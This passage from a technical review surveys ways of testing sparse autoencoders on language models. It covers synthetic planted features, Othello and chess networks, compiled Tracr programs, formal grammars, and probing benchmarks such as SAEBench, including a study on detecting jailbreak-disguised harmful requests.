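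### Planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Many earlier synthetic tests had only about twice as many features as dimensions, while SAEs for language models often have at least 32 latents per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues therefore planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so its size and sparsity matched the data.

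They compared four designs. TopK keeps exactly the $k$ most active latents on each input, while BatchTopK keeps an average of $k$ per input across a batch. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations several times, using larger and larger portions of its dictionary, which tends to put general features in the smallest portion.

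When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. With BatchTopK, for instance, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with their nearest match.

The chance level helps explain how a dictionary can reconstruct so much with the wrong features. The nearest of 3,200 random directions accounts for about $0.35^2$, or 12%, of an activation's squared length. A method could subtract that part, find the direction nearest to the remainder, and repeat. If each of 20 steps removed a tenth of what was left, $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, would remain. By this rough calculation, a random dictionary could explain close to 90% of the variance. SAEs compute all their latents in one pass and can't search like this, but with so many directions to choose from, explaining 67% is not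 strong evidence of recovery.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many features can be active, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The result is also a little surprising, because the number of active features in the data varied between activations, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. BatchTopK, unlike TopK, can follow this variation, so in principle it fits the data better.

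In a more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. The most common appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about one in 300,000. As mentioned earlier, three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features in this version, despite explaining about 71% of the variance. TopK explained about as much variance but recovered 43% of the features. Nearly all the features that any design recovered were common.

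These percentages are less surprising when weighted by how often the features occur. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If TopK found roughly the most common 43%, the 1,800 or so features it missed produced only about 1% of firings. Learning them would reduce an SAE's squared error very little. Missing them hardly matters for compressing activations, but it would be a serious problem for someone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

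### SynthSAEBench

Real features are unlikely to be independent, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include some of the relationships between them. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. Of these features, 10,880 belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, just as anything that is a golden retriever must also be a dog. At most one child of each parent can be active at a time. Weaker correlations link features throughout the set.

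The recommended dictionary has only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than there are true features. They trained five designs with L0 between 15 and 45, repeating each setting with five random starts:

| Design | Reconstruction | Recovery of directions and firing |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 |
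| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate | Intermediate, nearly equal to each other |
| Matching pursuit | Best | Poor |
| Standard SAE with a sparsity penalty | Poor | Poor |

The last row comes from a version with deeper trees, in which the other designs kept the same order.

For every SAE design, raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. To find out how much accuracy was possible, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear classifier on the correct labels for each of the 4,096 most common features, and these classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974. They had an advantage because the SAEs never received labels. But the result shows that a simple linear readout could detect these features, so superposition can't account for most of the SAEs' errors.

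#### Better reconstruction from worse features

The matching pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It finds the decoder direction that best matches the activation, subtracts the activation's component along that direction, and repeats the search on what remains, for $k$ steps in total. This is the same search as in the rough calculation above, except that the directions are learned.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features fixed. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As the overlap increased, matching pursuit explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less of the variance. The researchers conclude that matching pursuit uses accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error without learning the features themselves.

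This supports Bricken and colleagues' worry that iterative methods might be too strong, but for a different reason. They were concerned that these methods would find features the network can't access, whereas here the extra strength went into fitting overlaps. Iterative methods don't always fail this way, since Olshausen and Field's algorithm was also iterative and recovered its planted elements.

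### Why the two studies paint different pictures

Korznikov and colleagues found that most designs missed nearly all the planted features, while SynthSAEBench suggests that the best latents are fairly good. Much of the difference probably comes from how crowded the spaces are.

Suppose an SAE already had the right directions and measured each feature by its overlap with the activation. An active feature of strength 1 would give a value of about 1, but absent features would give non-zero values too, because their directions overlap with those of the active ones. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, these false values have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20}/\sqrt{100} = 0.45$. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would then reach 1 or more by chance, twice the number of active features. With 34 active features in 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.21, and an absent feature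 would almost never reach 1. This calculation ignores correlations and differences in strength, but it suggests the 100-dimensional problem is far harder for an encoder that works in one pass.

The studies also treat missing features differently. Korznikov and colleagues count every planted feature, so each omission lowers the score. SynthSAEBench scores the 4,096 latents and does not penalise the 12,000 or more features that have no latent. Its rarest features are much more common than those in the other study, with base rates of about one in 2,000.

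The two studies disagree about the designs as well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test plain TopK, so Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the SynthSAEBench data. They measured recovery by the average nearest cosine:

| Design | Explained variance, $k=20$ | Recovery, $k=20$ | Explained variance, $k=100$ | Recovery, $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
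| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK came first again, but Matryoshka, the best design in the original study, came last. Training may partly explain this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso modified their Matryoshka SAE's loss to revive latents that had stopped firing, and found that this improved recovery, especially at low L0. Neither 20 nor 100 is close to the true average of 34 active features, and the two teams used different scores. The ranking still changes too much with the training recipe to be a reliable guide for choosing a design.

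Korznikov and colleagues present these results as more evidence that a dictionary can reconstruct the data well without recovering the planted features. The absolute values support them, since BatchTopK explained 80% of the variance with an average cosine of only 0.32. But the designs with the best and worst reconstruction also had the best and worst recovery, respectively. Choosing the design with the best reconstruction would have been right here but wrong in the original study, where that design was matching pursuit.

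### What synthetic results imply about real networks

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test, a minimum that any good method should pass. Its synthetic activations are sparse sums of feature directions by construction, so the assumption behind SAEs holds. They argue that a method that fails even then is very unlikely to work on a real language model, where the assumption may be only partly true.

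This is a good argument, but it holds only if the synthetic problem is no harder than the real one in other respects. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic setting would only be harder, because real features are correlated. Correlation probably does make the problem harder, but real models also have many more dimensions (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B). If Gemma-2-2B's features had random directions, it would need more than $10^{60}$ of them for a typical feature to have a cosine of 0.35 with its nearest neighbour. Failure in 100 dimensions may therefore be partly due to crowding that no real model has. This objection applies less to SynthSAEBench. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

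The failure to find rare features probably carries over better, because such features add little to the average error in any number of dimensions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also conclude that SAEs are held back by their design and training, not by the hypothesis that features are directions. Their results support only part of this conclusion. They show that SAEs have a problem even when the hypothesis is true, so we can explain SAE failures without assuming it is false. But it could still be false for some features of real models, and that would cause further failures.

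Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure, because it shows only that a method works if real networks resemble the data. TopK's 99.9% result came from features that were independent and equally common, and a language model's features are probably neither. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that this simplified setup produced TopK's advantage, because on a language model, TopK dictionaries with partly random, frozen weights did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

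Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer some evidence that their data resemble real activations. Several patterns that researchers had seen in language models also appear in SynthSAEBench. For example, Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents despite poor reconstruction, classifiers trained on labels outperform SAEs, and precision trades off against recall. These matches make the benchmark more credible, but different causes can produce the same pattern, and the patterns were known before the benchmark existed.

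Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied many of them and mostly got the same ranking of designs. The ranking changed in at least one case, when the strength of each feature varied widely from one activation to the next. The standard SAE, otherwise among the worst, then had the highest MCC. Varying the settings also can't test structure that the benchmark leaves out, such as features that occupy a curved surface instead of a single direction.

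## Board games and compiled programs as networks with known variables

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model's activations. Synthetic activations come with such a list, but no network computed them. To get closer to having a list for activations that a network did compute, researchers have studied networks that play board games, networks whose weights they wrote themselves, and networks trained to follow a chosen circuit or grammar.

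### A board that the network never sees

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two small language models that predict the next move in a game. One was trained on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves, the other on 16 million chess games between people. Each has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. The models receive only the list of moves, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. Doing so reliably requires information about where the pieces are, so the model probably tracks the board internally. Researchers can replay the moves to find out exactly what was on each square at any point and label the activations accordingly.

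Tracking an Othello board is difficult because a disc's colour depends on all the moves since a player placed it. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour.

### Mine and theirs

Li and colleagues, who built the Othello network, trained probes (classifiers that learn from labelled examples) to read the board from the network's activations. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this early work needed a nonlinear probe. Nanda and colleagues then found that a linear probe was enough if discs were labelled "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) and "theirs" instead of black and white. In *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), a linear probe classified squares as empty, mine or theirs with 99.4% accuracy.

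A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. For a given disc, let $m$ be $+1$ if it belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ otherwise, and let $p$ be $+1$ if black is about to move and $-1$ if white is. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then

$$c = m\,p .$$

Suppose a linear probe computes $\alpha m + \beta p + \gamma$ from $m$ and $p$. Its output should be positive for black discs, where $(m,p)$ is $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, and negative for white discs, where $(m,p)$ is $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$. The two outputs for black discs add up to $2\gamma$, and so do the two outputs for white discs, so $2\gamma$ would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe for colour therefore fails even though the network has all the information.

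It makes sense that the network represents each disc as the mover's or the opponent's, because the rules are the same for both players and the legal moves depend only on which discs are the mover's own. The researchers' first labels were completely accurate about the game but did not match the network's variables.

The same mistake could lead a researcher testing a dictionary to prefer the wrong latent. Suppose a latent fires exactly when the disc on a certain square is "mine", and the researcher scores it against the label "black". If all four combinations of $m$ and $p$ are equally common, half of its firings are on black discs, and it fires on half of the black discs, so its F1 score is 0.5. A less informative latent that fires on *any* disc has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives it a higher F1 score of 0.67.

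Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretable latents usually follow the perspective of the player to move too. One chess latent fires for a knight on e2 when black is about to move and for a knight on e7 when white is. They suggest that it detects an opposing knight one square in front of the opponent's back rank. To avoid complications, they ran their tests only on positions where white was about to move, so "mine" and "white" meant the same thing.

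### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen and colleagues defined a board state property as any yes-or-no question about the position. For chess they used 768 properties, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. For Othello they used 128, two for each square, which record whether it holds one of the mover's discs and whether it holds one of the opponent's. They also chose strategic properties for chess, such as whether the player is in check.

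Their first metric, coverage, measures whether individual latents match individual properties. A latent counts as on when its activity exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum. For each property $g$ in the set $G$, the researchers find the latent $i$ that detects it best, and then average:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_{i,\,t}F_1(\phi_{i,t};g),$$

where $\phi_{i,t}$ is the on-off version of latent $i$. A dictionary scores 1 if every property has a latent that detects it perfectly.

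Board reconstruction measures how well the full board can be reconstructed from the latents together. The researchers use 1,000 games to find which board properties each latent indicates with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they mark a property as present whenever any latent that indicates it is active, then score the resulting board against the real one using F1.

A dictionary can do much better on reconstruction than on coverage. Suppose three latents each fire on a different arrangement of pieces that includes a white knight on f3. None fires without the knight there, but each fires in only 30% of the positions that have it, so each has an F1 of 0.46 for detecting the knight. If the arrangements never coincide, at least one latent fires in 90% of those positions, for a combined F1 of 0.95.

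Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, on activations after the sixth layer. These are the best results for pieces on squares:

| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

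Some gap is to be expected because only the probes had labels. But the probes show that nearly all the information about the board is present in linear form, and the SAEs rarely gave a single square its own latent. The high reconstruction scores come largely from latents for arrangements, like those in the knight example. An appendix gives lower chess scores for the best SAEs, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

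The Othello coverage score may also be too low. Cao and colleagues, who reused the evaluation code, point out that the code divides by 192 properties, including 64 for empty squares that it never scores, so no dictionary can exceed 0.667. If the original 0.52 came from the same calculation, the average over the scored properties was 0.78, and the random network's was 0.40.

SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents looked equally good on the older metrics of sparsity and how well the network predicted moves from their reconstructions. The larger SAEs did better on the new metrics, coverage and reconstruction.

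### Board properties that a random network also passes

The low scores in the first row of the table depend on excluding chess pieces on their starting squares. Karvonen and colleagues excluded them because most pieces haven't moved early in a game, so a latent that tracks only the move number can appear to detect them. For an SAE trained after the chess network's first layer, where probes find very little information about the board, including the starting squares raised the reconstruction score from 0.01 to 0.52.

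The strategic properties have no such protection, and the results vary enormously:

| Property | Linear probe, trained network | SAE coverage, trained network | SAE coverage, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| *En passant* capture is legal | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player can give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
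| Player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| There is a pin | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Coverage for queens was 0.96, but a dictionary for an untrained network with random weights reached 0.93. Karvonen and colleagues attribute such scores to properties that correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation. A property's frequency also affects the score. A latent that fires on every position has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the property's frequency $q$, so its F1 is $2q/(1+q)$, or 0.52 for a property that holds in 35% of positions. This probably explains the score for giving check, because a linear probe on the random network reached only 0.19, so there was little information to find.

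Even the probe on the trained network did poorly on forks and pins. The network may not represent these properties at all, or may not represent them linearly, so a dictionary that lacks them isn't necessarily wrong. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their lists reflect what researchers expected the network to represent.

### Later tests on the same games

Other researchers have since used the two metrics to compare SAE designs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports no significant difference between Matryoshka SAEs and four other designs on the chess network when L0 was at most 150. With more active latents, the Matryoshka SAEs did somewhat worse. The paper suggests that 150 or more active latents may be too many for a space of 512 dimensions, and it bases its main conclusions on Gemma-2-2B.

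Cao and colleagues compared eight dictionary designs on Othello. They chose dictionaries with similar sparsity (L0 between 184 and 260), but the reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. The less conventional designs in their selection might account for part of the range. They also took five of the dictionaries from Karvonen and colleagues and trained the other three on rescaled activations, so the designs weren't the only difference.

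They then tested whether the dictionaries could help detect illegal moves, a task beyond reading the board. They replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and measured how far the activations moved from the previous turn. This distance tended to be unusually short for illegal moves. A score based on it ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Measuring the distance in the latents of the best SAE design raised this to about 75%. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached 94%, so the dictionary helped but recovered only part of the available information.

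### Compiling a program into weights

With a board game, researchers know the state of the board but have to infer how the network represents it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) avoided this inference by building Tracr, a compiler that generates a network's weights from a program written in RASP. Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a small language, to describe what transformers can compute. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. RASP has matching operations for both kinds of layer.

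This RASP program computes the share of tokens so far that are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the variable `is_x` is $(1,0,0,1)$. For each position, the second line selects that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages `is_x` over the selected positions, which gives $(1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \tfrac12)$.

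Tracr builds a graph of these operations and works out which values each variable can take. It turns each operation on single positions into an MLP and each select-and-aggregate pair into an attention head, then arranges them in layers. It gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable. Finally, it fills in the weight matrices.

The compiled network for this program has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The MLP reads the dimension that marks the token "x" and writes 1 or 0 into the `is_x` dimension. The attention head attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, and writes the average of `is_x` into the `frac_prevs` dimension. At the third position of "xacx", each of the first three tokens has a weight of $\tfrac13$ and only the first is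 "x", so the head writes $\tfrac13$.

An SAE could learn the wrong dictionary even for this tiny network. After the MLP runs, the dimension for the token "x" and the `is_x` dimension are always both 1 or both 0. As with the coloured shapes, an SAE's usual penalty would favour a single merged latent, which reconstructs both perfectly with less total activity. No input can reveal the mistake, because the two dimensions never differ. But the attention head reads only `is_x`, so changing that dimension alone would change the output, while changing only the token dimension would not.

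*Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes a test of SAEs on four Tracr programs, including this one and two that sort lists. The method used SAE latents to separate the parts of the attention heads that took part in the computation from those that did not, and the separation was perfect. This shows that the method can find where the program runs, but a dictionary could pass the test with merged latents like the one above.

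### When training changes the variables

Tracr's perpendicular directions leave no superposition for an SAE to undo. Lindner and colleagues therefore kept the compiled weights and trained one additional matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions while matching both the original output and the original values at each layer. The program above still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. With 8 dimensions, the variables it needed mostly kept their own directions, the irrelevant tokens were no longer represented, and the codes for position overlapped. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of superposition in their toy models.

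For a program that sorts numbers, by contrast, the compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its activations had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original ones. The original program used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a number, while the compressed network seemed to store the target position as a single quantity along one dimension. As in Othello, a correct description of the task no longer described the network's variables, so a dictionary that recovered the new code perfectly would have failed a test based on the original program.

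Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, address a different objection to Tracr, that its weights are mostly zero and look nothing like those of trained networks. They train ordinary transformers to carry out a known circuit. Before training, they assign each step of the circuit to a component, such as an attention head. During training, they run the network on one input but replace a component's activation with its value for a second input. They make the corresponding swap in the original program and train the network to give the same answer as the program.

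For example, the program above outputs $\tfrac12$ at the second position of "xa". If `is_x` takes its values from "aa" instead, the output is 0, and the network must also output 0 after the corresponding swap. Gupta and colleagues also required that swapping the activation of an *unassigned* component not change the answer. Without this requirement, networks sometimes computed part of the answer in components that were supposed to be idle.

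The benchmark contains 86 such networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. It specifies which component holds each variable but not the direction or code the component uses, so it doesn't determine exactly what a dictionary's decoder directions should be. Gupta and colleagues point out that a good dictionary should still recover the variables' values. They did not test this because each network performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition.

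*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a network that avoids both problems. Each active neuron in its MLP adds a known vector to the output, and these vectors are the directions a dictionary should recover. They are known as certainly as planted vectors, but the network also uses them. An SAE trained on the MLP's outputs recovered them less accurately than a transcoder, a similar network that learns to predict those outputs from the MLP's inputs. The average cosine between a true vector and its nearest match was 52.6% higher for the transcoder.

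### Grammars

Formal languages also provide known variables, because a grammar determines what a network has to keep track of. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on three formal languages: matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. More than 99% of the networks' output was valid.

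The expressions put each operator before its arguments, so a network has to count how many arguments are still missing. The count starts at 1. An operator with two arguments adds 1, one with three arguments adds 2, and a digit subtracts 1. After a two-argument operator and a digit, the count is back at 1, so one more expression will complete the sequence.

Menon and colleagues found an SAE latent that fires exactly when this count is 1. They also found a latent in the bracket network that fires when more than a certain number of brackets are open, and latents in the English network for each part of speech. These latents would get very high automated interpretability scores.

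They then tested whether the networks used these latents by running each network on the SAE's reconstructions while holding one latent at a fixed value. If the network used the "one more expression" latent to decide when to stop, forcing it on should have ended expressions early. In the examples they report, the network still produced exactly the required number of expressions, between 1 and 8, whether they held the latent at zero or at its largest positive or negative value. Changing the adjective latent also had essentially no visible effect on the English network's sentences.

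The expression network must have computed some kind of count, since it could hardly have produced valid expressions without one. The latent correlated with the count, but the rest of the network apparently used a different source for it. A poor dictionary overall is unlikely to explain this, because with suitable settings the network remained about 99.9% accurate when run on the SAEs' reconstructions.

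That figure depended heavily on the settings, however. It comes from SAEs with a fixed number of active latents and no normalisation. Normalising both the inputs and the reconstructions reduced it to zero. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty consistently failed to produce any interpretable latents.

Menon and colleagues also trained SAEs with an added loss term that rewards latents for predictable effects on the output. With this term, adjusting the adjective latent did change how often nouns appeared, as it should in a grammar where only nouns can follow adjectives. But large adjustments also made the sentences ungrammatical, and the method found no useful latents for brackets or expressions. Menon and colleagues explain that the added term favours features with a nearly linear effect on the output, which a count does not have.

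### Whether the results carry over to language

Board properties differ from language-model features in ways that make some parts of the problem easier and others harder. An Othello game starts with 4 discs and gains one per move, up to 64, so an average position has about 34. About a quarter of the 128 properties are therefore true at once, whereas fewer than one latent in 200 fires on a given token in the language-model dictionaries described earlier. The 128 properties also fit into 512 dimensions without superposition, although superposition was the reason for using SAEs.

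Low coverage in Othello may partly reflect how many features are active at once. Describing the board square by square takes about 34 active latents, and an SAE under pressure to use fewer will tend to learn common arrangements instead. A rare feature of language, such as a particular script, creates much less of this pressure, so an SAE that merges squares won't necessarily merge rare features. But features of language that usually occur together could cause the same problem.

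A game's board can also be the wrong standard for a particular network. Cao and colleagues cite studies in which editing the Othello network's representation of the board changed its next move accordingly, which is good evidence that this network uses that representation. They also cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version trained on championship games instead of random ones. That network sometimes accepted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same board. A dictionary for it could lack clean board latents because the network had no consistent representation of the board.

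The failures in compiled and grammar-based networks probably carry over to larger models more readily, because they don't depend on density. Two variables that always occur together are liable to be merged into one latent in a network of any size, and standard SAE training doesn't require the rest of the network to use each latent. Menon and colleagues expect their negative result to hold in larger models but warn that natural language could add complications. As with synthetic data, successes are weaker evidence than failures. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, since nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

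Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe the general trade-off in *SAGE*. Toy models have features that are known in advance, but the models may not resemble real ones, while realistic tests require detailed knowledge of how a model performs a particular task. *SAGE* proposes automatically finding the activations relevant to a task and computing reference features from them, which allows tests on large models. But these reference features are estimates and can be wrong, just as black and white were the wrong features for Othello.

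## Testing features against labelled concepts

Researchers can label every square of a game board at every move, but not everything a text might express. But people have labelled plenty of text for properties such as its language, its topic or the profession of the person it describes. If a dictionary has a latent for French, a researcher should be able to identify French text from that latent alone. These tests cover only concepts that people have labelled, but they work on real language models.

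### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe reads a concept from all the numbers in an activation, while a sparse probe reads it from only a few latents. The researcher runs the language model on labelled texts, passes the activations through the SAE, and looks for latents that behave differently on texts with and without the concept. If $z_{ji}$ is the activity of latent $i$ on text $j$, and $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the positive and negative training texts, each latent gets the score

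$$s_i = \left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} z_{ji}\right| .$$

The researcher keeps the $k$ highest-scoring latents (often one or five), trains a simple classifier on their activations, and measures its accuracy on new texts.

Suppose there are 100 French texts and 100 English ones. Latent A has an activity of 4 on 80 of the French texts and 10 of the English ones, and is inactive on the rest. Its averages are 3.2 and 0.4, so its score, the difference between them, is 2.8. Latent B has an activity of 10 on 30 French texts and is inactive on all the others, so its score is 3.0. With $k=1$, the rule picks B. If new texts follow the same proportions, a classifier that labels a text French whenever B fires is right about 30 French texts and all 100 English ones, an accuracy of 65%. Using latent A instead would have given 85%. With $k=2$, the classifier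 can use both latents. If B fires on 15 of the 20 French texts that A misses, labelling a text French when either fires gives an accuracy of 92.5%.

A low score for a single latent can therefore mean that the rule missed a better latent with smaller activities. A much higher score with five latents than with one suggests that the concept is spread over several latents.

### Removing a concept from a probe

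Two related tasks test whether a few latents contain all the information about a concept and little else. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a post announcing a collection of SAE tests, explain spurious correlation removal (SCR) with biographies of professors and nurses. They train a classifier to tell the professions apart using only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely partly on gender. Then they set the latents most closely associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

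$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

where $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the classifier's accuracies before and after the change, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession without the bias. If these are 65%, 74% and 95%, the score is $9/30 = 0.3$.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses texts that each belong to one of several classes, such as professions. Researchers train a probe for each class, zero the latents most relevant to one class, and measure how much each probe's accuracy drops. The score is the drop for that class's probe minus the average drop for the others. If zeroing the nurse latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, the score for nurses is 0.12.

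Both tasks change latents and measure the effect on classifiers that the researchers trained, rather than on the language model's own behaviour.

### What SAEBench collects

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) published the full collection of eight measures in a paper with the same title. Besides sparse probing, SCR and TPP, the measures include automated interpretability and a check of how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations. Two others involve editing the model's behaviour. RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others, and an unlearning test checks whether an edit can remove dangerous knowledge of biology.

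The eighth measures absorption, in which one latent takes over part of another's function. Because "short" always starts with S, a latent for "short" can include the "starts with S" direction. The "starts with S" latent then doesn't have to fire on that word, which makes the code sparser but leaves an arbitrary gap in a latent that otherwise looks reliable. To find such gaps, the researchers train a probe to recognise first letters, look for words where the probe is right and the main latent fails, and check whether another latent supplies the missing direction.

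Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels, although other designs reconstructed activations better. Larger dictionaries had better reconstructions and higher automated interpretability scores, but in most designs they did worse on absorption and SCR. Choosing a dictionary by reconstruction alone would have missed these differences. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in the smaller model Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and spelling less clearly.

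The SAE designs scored about the same on sparse probing. All of them did much better than a probe restricted to individual dimensions of the residual stream, which had an accuracy of 0.65. This shows that latents are better units than raw dimensions for these concepts. But if superposition holds, single dimensions should be poor units anyway, so a stricter comparison would let the competing probe use the whole activation.

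### Sparse probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made that comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page, an athlete plays basketball or an address is in Manhattan. Their main experiments used a layer of Gemma-2-9B, and they repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B. They reasoned that if latents match the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should be less likely to learn spurious patterns in the training data. They expected this advantage to be largest when good training data are hard to get.

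Trying many SAEs and reporting only the best test score exaggerates their value. To avoid this, the team simulated a researcher who chooses a method for each task using separate validation data. The initial options were five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The team tested whether adding SAE probes to these options improved the test score, measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance).

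With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the simulated researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The team then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, and the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. When the team flipped up to half the training labels, the validation data became unreliable, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did worse on average.

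In the most revealing test, the team changed the language, the wording or the kind of example between training and testing on eight tasks. Logistic regression usually performed better. One latent recognised the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. A description such as "mentions of living rooms" would fit the English data very well but still be wrong about what activates the latent.

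When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token, the SAE probes' win rate against ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token, and when the team gave them a good way to combine tokens too, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe this as a repeated pattern in which promising SAE results disappeared whenever they found a stronger baseline.

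### Detecting harmful intent

*Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on a safety problem by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team tried to detect harmful requests, even when a jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's refusals) disguised them. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets with new jailbreaks. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as requests to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

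Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new prompts. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Because the SAE had learned from ordinary text, the team trained it further on conversations, which closed only about half the gap.

The team offered two possible explanations. The model might not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case the linear probe combines many features and the SAE should not have a single latent for it. Alternatively, the model might represent it as one concept that the SAE failed to learn. Another result suggests that the first explanation isn't enough. A linear probe trained on the SAE's full reconstruction could combine any number of latents, but it too did significantly worse on the new prompts than a probe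 trained on the original activations. The SAE had therefore lost some useful information, whether or not the model represents harmful intent as one concept.

The SAE did help clean the data by exposing differences in formatting, such as prompts ending in brackets, that a probe could have used instead of harmfulness. Removing these differences probably helped the ordinary probes, so the comparison somewhat understates the SAE's usefulness. Smith and colleagues nevertheless gave SAE research a lower priority, citing other negative results as well as their own. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour.

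### Concepts that nobody has labelled

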